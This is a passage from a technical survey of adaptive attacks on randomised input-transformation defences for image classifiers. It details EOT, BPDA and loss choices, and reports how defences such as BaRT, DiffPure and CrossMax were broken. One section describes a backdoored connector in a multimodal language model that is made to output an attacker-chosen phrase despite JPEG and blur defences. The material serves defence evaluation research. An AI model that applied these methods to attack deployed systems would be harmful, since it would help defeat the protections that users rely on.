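The standard attack on random transformations grew out of the dispute, described earlier, about whether a moving camera makes adversarial road signs harmless. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that it mostly does. They printed perturbed pictures of stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, an object detector recognised 65% of the unaltered signs but 29% of those perturbed with an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it recognised 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the perturbed ones, so the perturbation had almost no effect.

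The experiment was weak evidence for such a broad claim. The detector missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. Distance also made one attack more effective. When the researchers prepared the signs with a one-step attack on a separate traffic-sign classifier, recognition fell from 47% at 0.5 metres to 7% at 1.5 metres. More importantly, none of the attacks accounted for the camera's movement. Lu and colleagues recognised this gap and asked whether someone could construct examples that stayed adversarial under most viewing conditions.

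Athalye and colleagues showed that it was possible, using expectation over transformation (EOT). They chose a distribution $T$ of transformations and a wrong label $y'$, then looked for a picture $x'$ that solved

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y'\mid t(x'))\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big] < \varepsilon.$$

Here $P$ is the probability the network assigns to the wrong label, and $d$ measures the visible difference between the original and altered pictures after transformation. In practice, they replaced the fixed limit with a penalty on $d$.

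They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using random rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. Across 1,000 new random transformations of each attacked picture, the network returned the attacker's chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. It returned the correct label 0.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the original pictures.

For solid objects, they used rendering from a random viewpoint as the transformation and optimised the object's surface colours. On 200 combinations of object and wrong label, the average success rate was 83.4%. They also printed the turtle described earlier and a baseball. The network labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and gave another wrong label in 31.

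These results refute the claim that changing viewpoints make adversarial examples harmless, but they don't show that every random defence fails within a small perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation, so a defender can hope that a wide enough range will require a larger one than the budget allows.

To test this against a fixed budget, an attacker combines EOT with PGD:

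$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(\theta, t_j(x^{i}), y\big)\Big)\right)$$

At each step, the attacker draws $m$ new transformations $t_1,\dots,t_m$, computes a gradient through each, and updates the image using the average gradient. Averaging 25 draws reduces the random error in the gradient to about a fifth of that from a single draw, but each step takes 25 times as much computation. If the transformation includes rounding, the attacker uses BPDA to compute the gradient for each draw.

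The attack must draw new random transformations at every step. Xie and colleagues tested their resizing defence with an attack that used the same 21 patterns throughout, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded that the resulting perturbations overfitted those patterns. Their own attack on the same defence used new draws and succeeded.

### When averaging makes no difference

Many testers have assumed that random defences defeat plain PGD, so an attacker needs EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, using a defence that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 50 gradient computations per picture. The EOT attack took ten steps and averaged the gradients from five random rotations at each step, while plain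 PGD took 50 steps with one rotation each.

Both attacks made the system misclassify every picture it had originally classified correctly. When they had to produce one particular wrong label, each succeeded 99.0% of the time.

Plain PGD works here because it effectively averages gradients across steps. Each step barely changes the image, so the random errors in successive gradients partly cancel, while the directions that work for most rotations add up.

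Gao and colleagues then returned to five published defences that others had broken with 100% success rates using averaged gradients. They used the original attack code but took only one draw per step.

| Defence | Original attack (steps × draws) | Attack without averaging (steps) | Success without averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 | 100 |
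| Random pruning inside the network | 500 × 10 | 500 | 100 |
| Keeping only each layer's largest outputs | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 | 98.4 |
| Detecting attacks by adding noise | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

Only the first two randomly transform the image before classifying it. The fourth isn't random, but its gradients are so erratic that the original attackers averaged them over random perturbations of the image.

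Gao and colleagues attribute these results to running plain PGD for more steps with a smaller step size. The last two attacks did make both changes. The attack on random crops needed smaller steps but no more of them. The attacks on resizing and pruning needed neither change, and the one on resizing succeeded with a fifth of the steps. For resizing and pruning, at least, the randomness was never much of an obstacle to an attacker who took it into account.

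Averaging gradients over several random draws does help an attack when the randomness is strong enough. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks that classify pictures with added Gaussian noise, using 1,000 gradient computations per picture and aiming for a specific wrong label. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 128 colour levels), plain PGD succeeded on 34.8% of pictures, while an attack that averaged ten draws at each of 100 steps succeeded on 40.3%.

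The best step size depends on whether the attack averages gradients over random transformations, as EOT does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, plain PGD worked better with small steps and EOT with larger ones, probably because averaged gradients are more reliable. A tester who uses the same step size for both may therefore misjudge which attack is stronger.

A defence that needs a lot of computation can discourage testers from running enough attack steps or random draws. DiffPure adds noise to each picture and then removes it using a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. According to Gao and colleagues, the DiffPure paper used 100 PGD steps with 20 to 30 draws per step. That is at most 3,000 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the original attack on random crops. When Gao and colleagues tried an attack, eight CIFAR-10 pictures took several hours on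 their graphics card, and they didn't complete the evaluation. They had reason to doubt DiffPure's robustness, but they didn't show that it fails.

### Changing the loss

An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. If the correct class scores 110 points higher than every other class, converting the scores into probabilities gives each wrong class about $10^{-48}$. 32-bit numbers can't represent anything that small, so the software stores zero and the gradient vanishes. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large number could therefore make it look robust without changing any of its answers.

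An attacker can avoid this by working with the scores directly:

$$L(x) = \max_{k\neq y} g_k(x) - g_y(x)$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$. The loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest score, and its gradient doesn't vanish just because the network is confident.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, measured how much the choice of loss can affect an attack's results. They ran four attacks on dozens of published defences. A version of PGD using cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy up to 89 percentage points higher than the strongest of the four attacks. With a loss based on differences between scores, and scaled so that multiplying every score by the same positive number has no effect, the largest gap was under 12 points.

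Tramèr and colleagues add that a higher loss should always mean a stronger attack. An average loss can fail this test when the system votes over several draws. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points in two draws and trails by 1 in the third. An attack that makes it trail by 60 in the third draw greatly increases the average loss, but the correct class still wins the vote. Making it trail by 1 in the first two draws would change the answer while raising the average loss far less. The attacker can fix this by capping the loss for each draw once that draw's answer is wrong. The cap would be a mistake if the system averaged scores instead of voting.

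Tramèr and colleagues also recommend trying a separate attack that aims for a chosen wrong class, and using black-box methods when the loss is hard to differentiate. Different attacks may succeed on different pictures, so the tester should count a picture as robust only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools the classifier on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half, each alone leaves accuracy at 50%, but an attacker who picks the better one for each picture can reduce it to zero.

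A good score against AutoAttack, the widely used package of Croce and Hein's four attacks, isn't enough to show that a random defence works, though they consider the package suitable for such defences. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) ran AutoAttack with its default settings and ten draws per gradient against defences that combine many random transformations. They ran it only once, but it left accuracy much higher than an ordinary EOT attack did, on both CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

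### Scoring a random classifier

A randomised classifier may label the same picture correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next, so the tester needs a rule for deciding whether an attack has succeeded. The rule should match the deployed system. If an adversarial picture causes an error on 60% of draws, a system that uses one draw is wrong 60% of the time, while a system that takes a majority vote over 500 draws is wrong almost every time if the errors all give the same label.

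Accuracy on a single submission overstates the protection if the threat model allows repeated attempts. An attacker who submits the same picture 20 times, with a 10% chance of success each time, has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testing a defence that votes or averages over random runs with too few runs exaggerates the attacker's success. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) noticed this in *Stochastic Security* while testing a defence that makes 1,500 small random changes to a picture in each run and averages the network's scores over many runs. When they averaged about 10 runs, many pictures got different labels from one test to the next, but with about 150 runs the same pictures consistently got the correct label. Earlier evaluations had often used a single run or between 10 and 30.

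The error grows because an attack checks for success repeatedly. If the network classifies a picture correctly on 60% of draws and the attack has no effect, a majority vote over 15 draws will still be wrong about 21% of the time. If the tester checks after each of 50 steps and stops at the first wrong answer, the attack will almost certainly appear to succeed.

Hill and colleagues avoid most of these false successes by checking in two stages. At each step, they use 15 draws to compute the gradient and look for a wrong answer. When they find one, they classify the picture again using 150 new draws and count a success only if the answer is still wrong. In the example above, a second vote over 151 draws would reduce the chance of a false success during the whole attack to about 7%. Their attack gained little from averaging more than about 20 draws per gradient, so only the second check needed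 the larger number.

This rule favours the defender, and Hill and colleagues were testing their own defence, but their reasoning is sound. Some tests in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* are even more generous, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong on all ten draws. A picture that causes errors on 90% of draws would count as a success only 35% of the time. If accuracy is close to zero even under this rule, the defence has clearly failed.

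Whichever rule the tester uses, the final score should come from new draws of the random transformation, made after the attack has finished. The tester should also run the scoring procedure with a perturbation budget of zero. Any errors in that run are due to the random transformation, not the attacker.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

Gradient masking often shows up as results that a competent attack could not produce. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should not work better than a white-box one. With an unlimited perturbation budget, an attacker can replace the picture with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. Rakin and colleagues' MNIST result, described earlier, fails a similar test.

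Pintor and colleagues recommend checking a small sample for missing or unstable gradients before running the full attack, and checking afterwards whether the attack converged. They warn that an evaluation can pass all their checks and still miss a stronger attack. The checklist below combines their indicators with those of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and adds the problems specific to random transformations.

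| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The attack leaves out an inference transformation or uses the training version | Attack the complete deployed system |
| The gradient is zero, or the software returns an error | Use BPDA |
| The perturbation fools the system with the stand-in but not the real one | Find a closer stand-in and use it only in the backward pass |
| The loss changes sharply after a tiny change to the picture, or between draws | Average more draws, or take more and smaller steps |
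| The loss is still improving at the last step | Run more steps and try other step sizes |
| The attack uses the same few random draws throughout | Make new draws at every step |
| A one-step attack works better than an iterative one | Change the step size or the loss |
| A black-box attack works better than a white-box one | Look for masked gradients, and include the black-box result in the final score |
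| Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that PGD missed | Restart PGD from many points and change the loss |
| A much larger budget barely lowers accuracy, or an unlimited one leaves it above zero | Fix the attack before reporting any result |
| The tester tried only one loss, or only a standard package | Design a loss that matches how the system combines its draws |
| Repeating the scoring with new draws changes many verdicts | Use more draws to confirm each success |

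## What adaptive attacks have found

Since 2018, researchers have retested many published defences that transform their inputs, using attacks that take the transformations into account. Accuracy usually fell far below the original claims, and often below what adversarial training achieves without any transformation.

### The first defences to fall

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference in 2018, all said to resist white-box attacks. Their attacks defeated six completely and one partly. Four of the six changed the input before the network classified it.

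*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* reported 64–66% accuracy with image quilting against an attacker who didn't know about it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked each of the paper's transformations separately. They used EOT for random crops, BPDA for rounding and JPEG compression, and both together for quilting and total variance minimisation. Accuracy fell to 0%, even with the strongest transformation. The attack needed a root-mean-square change of only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 colour levels per value.

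Accuracy with random resizing and padding also fell to 0%, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. This was measured under the rule described earlier, which favors the defense by counting an attack as successful only if the network is wrong on all ten draws. In Xie and colleagues' own strongest test, Inception-v3 had kept 32.8% accuracy.

Thermometer encoding is a form of rounding that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Each position in the row stands for a threshold and holds a one if the pixel value exceeds it. With 16 evenly spaced thresholds, the cat's red value of 120 becomes seven ones followed by nine zeros. If an attacker raises it to 128, it becomes eight ones followed by eight zeros. The network can attach a separate weight to each threshold, and the encoding has no useful gradient.

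Thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 under an attack its designers had built for it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced this to 0% using BPDA with a smooth ramp in place of each threshold. The designers had also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had obtained with adversarial training alone. The network had trained on examples from the designers' weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

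### Noise before squeezing

Feature squeezing had failed against attackers who knew about the rounding, and a natural fix was to make the squeezing random. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, proposed Randomized Squeezing, which adds uniform noise between −δ and δ to each pixel and then rounds or smooths the image. It requires no retraining and runs the network only once per image.

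They first tested it against attackers who knew the network but not the defence. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over nine attacks, with δ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks started from pictures the network had classified correctly, so accuracy on attacked pictures can exceed accuracy on ordinary ones.

| Squeezing step | Attacked, no noise | Clean, no noise | Attacked, with noise | Clean, with noise |
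|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 30.6 | 69.4 | 68.0 | 63.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 52.1 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 61.0 |
| Median filter (2 × 2) | 68.1 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 57.0 |

Rounding adds almost nothing once the noise is present, for the reason given in the earlier jitter calculation. At four bits the levels are 17 apart, and noise of up to 25.5 in either direction spans exactly three rounding steps, so the rounding error averages to zero and the network in effect receives a noisy picture. The median filter did slightly worse with noise than without it.

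Sharad and colleagues ran white-box tests on 100 ImageNet pictures, giving the attacker a random wrong label for each. Randomized Squeezing, random crops and region-based classification all failed. Region-based classification normally takes a majority vote over 10,000 random points near the picture, but the researchers tested a single point, reasoning that an attacker could aim to defeat the majority.

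The randomness forced attackers to use more steps and larger perturbations. Without it, attacks raised the probability of the wrong label to 80% in fewer than 20 steps. Against Randomized Squeezing, reaching 60% took about 45 steps with δ = 0.1 and 140 with δ = 0.2. Attacks on the deterministic defences succeeded with perturbations of normalised Euclidean size below 0.02, compared with more than 0.035 for Randomized Squeezing at δ = 0.2.

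Sharad and colleagues suggest that this protection might be enough where an attacker has little time or can make only small changes. The extra steps add little protection, since 140 steps are still far fewer than testers routinely use. The larger perturbation matters more, but the researchers didn't measure accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, so the result can't be compared directly with adversarial training. Noise of this strength, up to 51 levels per value, also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

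### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by the time of their own study in 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected, using well-known techniques. They contacted the designers, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

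Mixup inference, one of the thirteen defenses, shows how little an attacker may need. It blends each input picture with randomly chosen ones, classifies many such blends and averages the outputs. If the attacked picture makes up half of every blend, a perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to 4. But the attacked picture's contrast also halves, so the perturbation is as large as before relative to that picture, and the other picture acts as very strong noise.

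Blending is a weighted average, so an attacker using PGD can compute a gradient through it without a differentiable substitute. The attacker can also draw new pictures to blend at each step. Tramèr and colleagues group the lessons of their attacks into six themes. Mixup inference illustrates only one, that the attack should cover the full defence, including any input processing.

Another of the thirteen, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. It illustrates four of the themes, including the need for a strong adaptive attack during adversarial training. Several designers had claimed that their method combined with adversarial training was stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself, as thermometer encoding had been. They conclude that claims for the underlying ideas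 need a strong adaptive test, not that the ideas are worthless.

*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) built adaptive attacks against ensembles based on different transformations and concluded that the ensembles could not provide the expected robustness. Some designers had hoped that an attacker who could beat one transformation would struggle against several.

### A barrage of transformations

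The most ambitious defence of this kind was the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019. It has 25 kinds of transformation, including crops, blur, noise, JPEG compression and colour changes. For each picture, it randomly chooses several transformations, their strengths and their order. Raff and colleagues reported that its accuracy under attack on ImageNet was 24 times that of earlier defences.

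The original evaluation of BaRT used a poor adaptive attack. Because some of the transformations have no useful gradient, the attack computed gradients through small neural networks, each trained to imitate one transformation. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* rebuilt BaRT and compared this attack with two alternatives. The tests used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and 40 attack steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The right-hand column is for a version of BaRT using only the transformations that have exact gradients.

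| Gradient used by the attacker | Full BaRT | BaRT with exact gradients available |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Imitation networks | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact gradients where possible | 25.2 | 26.1 |

Ignoring the transformations in the backward pass worked better than approximating them with neural networks. One reason is that each output pixel of these networks depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a crop can move the contents of a 224-pixel-wide image much further. The networks had also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already changed. When several transformations are applied in sequence, one bad approximation can distort the gradient for the whole sequence.

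Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind that they could. They started from 33 transformations, all with exact gradients, and used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each one. Standard EOT with twice the usual budget reduced this version's accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% to 70.8%, which looks like excellent protection.

They improved the attack in three ways:

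1. It averaged the network's scores over the random draws first, then compared the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong one. This gave steadier gradients than averaging a separate loss for each draw.
2. It gave more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through the network's skip connections, which carry information past a block of layers unchanged. Earlier work had found that this helps adversarial examples transfer between networks. Each random draw behaves a little like a different network.
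3. It used momentum, which adds a fading memory of previous gradients to each step, and combined six versions of momentum that faded at different rates.

The full attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%. Accuracy was 51% when the attack ran without momentum and 23% when the new form of momentum was the only change. Testing only with standard EOT would have overstated the defence's robustness by more than 60 percentage points.

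AutoAttack did worse still. Its standard settings left accuracy at 85.5%, and its mode for random defences left it at 88.6%, almost the same as with no attack. One reason is that AutoAttack usually stops working on a picture after the first wrong answer. Against a random classifier, that answer may be luck, and the attacker would do better to continue until the classifier gets most random draws wrong.

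The results on CIFAR-10 were better. At a budget of 8/255, the tuned defence kept 33.8% accuracy under standard EOT and 29.9% under the improved attack. An ordinary network had 0%, so the transformations, together with training on them, gave some protection. They also reduced clean accuracy from 95.1% to 81.1%.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about as much and protected more pictures. The next step was to combine the two defenses, using the improved attack to generate the training examples. The table shows percentage accuracy.

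| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8 | 8.7 | 80.7 | 41.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 46.9 |

Adding adversarial training helped considerably on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues used 50 attack steps per training example, five times the usual number, but the attack needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy stops falling. The network therefore trained mostly on weak adversarial examples. Training with a thousand steps might work, but it required too much computation for them to try.

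Random transformations are awkward to combine with adversarial training. The defender has to run the same attack on every training picture, so the randomness that slows down an attacker also slows down training.

### Purifying pictures with a diffusion model

DiffPure (2022) adds noise to each picture and removes it with a diffusion model. Its advantage over rounding and median filters is that the diffusion model has learned what natural pictures look like, so it can restore detail that the noise destroyed.

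The DiffPure paper reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, close to the best adversarially trained networks. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reduced this to about 47% using PGD with EOT. They computed gradients through a shortened version of the purification process because exact gradients through the diffusion model take so much computation.

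Kassis and colleagues (2024) found errors in the code that earlier attacks had used to compute gradients through the diffusion model. After they corrected the errors, measured robustness fell drastically when the system classified a single purified copy of the input. Voting over several copies preserved some protection against perturbations within the standard budgets.

Purification also takes a lot of computation. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) reports that a diffusion-based defence uses 594 billion arithmetic operations per picture, about 131 times the 4.5 billion used by the small image classifier it was meant to protect.

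### Several resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes the published defence closest to the two-part idea. The defence was inspired by the human eye, which makes small, involuntary movements and sees less detail away from the centre of its view. People therefore recognise a cat from a stream of shifted and blurred images, while an ordinary classifier receives one sharp, still picture.

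For a CIFAR picture, which is 32 pixels wide, the system prepares the input as follows:

1. It makes copies at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and enlarges them all to 32 again.
2. It adds random noise to each copy, both at the reduced size and after enlargement. The noise has a strength of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 colour levels.
3. It shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels in each direction, and slightly changes its contrast and the strength of its colours.
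4. It stacks the four copies, so that the network receives 12 values at each position instead of three.

The network trains on such stacks of four copies and receives new ones at inference, with random changes drawn from the same distribution as in training. It classifies all four copies together, so nothing penalises differences between the outputs for separate copies, as a consistency loss would.

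The small copies limit what an attacker can do. Each pixel in the copy of width 4 summarises a block of 8 by 8 pixels in the original. Simple averaging cancels a change that raises half the values in a block by 8 levels and lowers the other half by 8, but preserves one that raises them all by 8. The attacker therefore has to use coarse patterns to affect this copy, which has only 48 values compared with 3,072 in the original. Coarse patterns are also more likely to resemble something a person would recognise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their own model, the changes often looked like features of the target class.

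The second half of the design uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the features in earlier layers still mostly indicated a dog. They made predictions from several layers and combined them with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer.

Suppose that three layers give "tabby cat" and "desktop computer" these scores: 5 and 3, 6 and 3, and 0 and 30. The attacker has fooled only the third layer, but very strongly. The average scores are 3.7 for the cat and 12 for the computer, so averaging gives the wrong answer. CrossMax works in three steps:

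1. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves 0 and −2, 0 and −3, and −30 and 0.
2. For each class, it subtracts the highest remaining score across the layers. Here that is 0 for both classes, so nothing changes.
3. It takes the median for each class, which is 0 for the cat and −2 for the computer. The cat wins.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the *k*-th highest score instead of the median when the predictions come from layers of one network. In a separate experiment, they combined ten ordinary networks using CrossMax. At a budget of 6/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 17 times as high as with ordinary averaging.

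Without adversarial training, they reported that the complete system's robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised this to about 78% and 51%. If these figures had held up, a network trained on noisy, jittered copies of images would have matched or beaten the results of years of work on adversarial training.

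CrossMax, however, hides gradients. In the example, the computer's median comes from the first layer, so a slight change in the second or third layer's scores doesn't affect the result. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to fool the first layer. If another layer supplies the median later in the attack, the gradient changes abruptly. The experiment with ten networks used two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack, so we can't tell from it how much of the seventeenfold gain came from hidden gradients. The random noise and shifts also make each gradient less reliable.

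In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang and colleagues attacked the defence with these problems in mind. The first version of their paper contained a serious bug, which Fort documented in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack was supposed to change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, but some changes reached 160. An attacker allowed changes that large could turn any picture completely grey, so the first results were weak evidence of how well the defence works.

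Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and repeated the attack within the proper budget. Accuracy fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The 61.8% figure is about ten points below the defence's headline claim, possibly because they attacked a different version of the system.

Fort is right that the defence keeps some robustness under a properly limited attack, whereas an ordinary network would have almost none. He also argues that successful attacks on strong versions of the defence often look meaningful to people, so the usual way of measuring robustness may need rethinking. A perturbation that makes a dog look like a car to people shouldn't count against the classifier, for the same reason that Jacobsen and colleagues' altered digits shouldn't keep their old labels.

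That could explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them. Adversarially trained networks keep the correct label for more than 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures at the same budget, which would be hard to explain if 8 levels were enough to change what most pictures show. Asking people to label the attacked pictures, without showing them the originals, would be a better test than judging whether the perturbations look meaningful.

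### Proposals and tests from 2026

Random resizing and rounding still appear in new defences such as MOAT, which protects a classifier's speed more than its accuracy. Some vision transformers (networks that divide a picture into patches) save computation by dropping unimportant patches. An attacker can alter the picture so that the network keeps nearly all of them, which wastes time and energy. MOAT resizes each picture by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, applies a median filter and then JPEG compression, without retraining the network.

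Goyal and colleagues ran their tests on 500 ImageNet pictures at an attack budget of 8/255. For the larger of their two networks, the attack raised the computation per picture from 3.12 to 3.98 billion operations, and MOAT reduced it to 3.26 billion. MOAT also raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 65.1% to 73.7%, but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 83.5% to 76.5%.

The attacker in these tests knew the network but did not account for MOAT. Goyal and colleagues discuss an adaptive attacker but do not test one. They argue that random resizing would force such an attacker to use EOT and that JPEG's rounding would make gradients unreliable. Both obstacles are real, but researchers have had methods for handling each since 2018. The results therefore show that MOAT works against attackers who are unaware of it.

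In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the adaptive test on PandaGPT, a system that answers questions about pictures, sound and text. A small component called the connector translates features of a picture into a form that the system's language model can process. They tampered with the connector, then altered pictures to make the system produce a phrase of their choice. Without a defence, this worked 99.5% of the time. The table shows the attack's success rate, in per cent, when the system transformed each picture before processing it.

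| Transformation | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.0 | 88.5 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Slight blur (σ = 0.5) | 29.5 | 98.0 |
| Stronger blur (σ = 1.5) | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 82.0 | 98.8 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.0 | 99.0 |

The attackers adapted by using a smooth approximation of JPEG, computing gradients directly through the blur, and replacing rounding with the identity in the backward pass. Rounding to four bits had stopped every attack before they adapted, but stopped almost none afterward. Heavy JPEG compression kept the most protection, but the attack still succeeded against it more than 80% of the time.

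The conditions favoured the attacker. The budget was 32/255, four times the usual one, and the transformations were fixed, so the attacker had no random draws to prepare for. The connector also already contained a backdoor, a hidden response that suitable inputs could trigger. PGD still produced the chosen phrase for 81.5% of pictures when the connector had no backdoor, but Wang and colleagues don't report how the transformations affected that attack. Despite these conditions, the results closely resemble those of Arnab and colleagues in 2017, who found that JPEG and blur gave large gains against an attacker who hadn't prepared for them but only a few points against one who had.

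### How the results compare with adversarial training

The next table lists the results that include an accuracy at a stated budget. "Earlier test" means the designers' own figure, except for BaRT and the tuned random transformations, where it means the accuracy under a weaker attack that Sitawarin and colleagues ran on their own versions of these defenses.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy in earlier test (%) | Accuracy after stronger attack (%) |
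|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quilting and related transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (root mean square) | 64–66 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 8/255 | 32.8 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 80 | 30 |
| BaRT, rebuilt | Imagenette | 16/255 | 52.3 | 25.2 |
| Tuned random transformations | Imagenette | 16/255 | 70.8 | 6.3 |
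| Tuned random transformations | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 33.8 | 29.9 |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71 | 47 |
| Multi-resolution stack with CrossMax | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 61.8 | 10.9 |
| Multi-resolution stack with CrossMax | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 47.9 | 13.6 |

The earlier figures for quilting and resizing come from attacks with different budgets, and the resizing figure counts only images that the network had classified correctly beforehand. The drops in those rows are therefore approximate.

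RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that the adversarially trained version of their defence beat the best existing entries by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. That puts the best entries of August 2024 at about 73% and 42%, both at 8/255. Those entries use much larger models and more training data than the adversarially trained networks of 2017, so they are a demanding comparison. But even the 2017 result of 46% on CIFAR-10 is higher than every figure in the last column for that dataset except DiffPure's. DiffPure scores about the same as the 2017 result but requires far more computation for each picture.

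A developer could still hope to gain a few points by adding transformations to a strong adversarially trained network. The multi-resolution defence with adversarial training, at a claimed 78%, is the most prominent example. Zhang and colleagues' attack doesn't show how much of that 78% would remain, because their starting figures are closer to those of the version without adversarial training. Combining adversarial training with either thermometer encoding or tuned random transformations gave less robustness on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training alone. In both cases the transformations had weakened the attack that generated the training examples.

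## Checking whether the protection comes from missing invariance

Training makes the classifier ignore certain transformations, and the inference step then uses the same transformations to disrupt an attack. Gao and colleagues argue that these two aims conflict. As explained earlier, the inference step has no effect on a fully invariant classifier $F$, including on attacked pictures. If a perturbation makes $F$ label the cat "desktop computer", $F$ gives the same label to every shifted, rounded or noisy copy of the attacked cat.

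This argument shows only that a fully invariant classifier gains no further robustness from the inference step. It doesn't establish how robust $F$ is by itself, and training may have made $F$ more robust.

It also requires invariance on attacked pictures, but developers usually train on ordinary ones. A network could classify every transformed copy of an ordinary cat photograph consistently and still give inconsistent answers for copies of an attacked photograph. Gao and colleagues mention that future defences might use this difference.

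### A model with one number per input

Gao and colleagues prove the conflict in a simple setting. Each input is a single number $x$, and its label $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Given the label, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1. The best classifier returns the sign of $x$. An attacker may move $x$ by up to ε, and always moves it towards the wrong side of zero.

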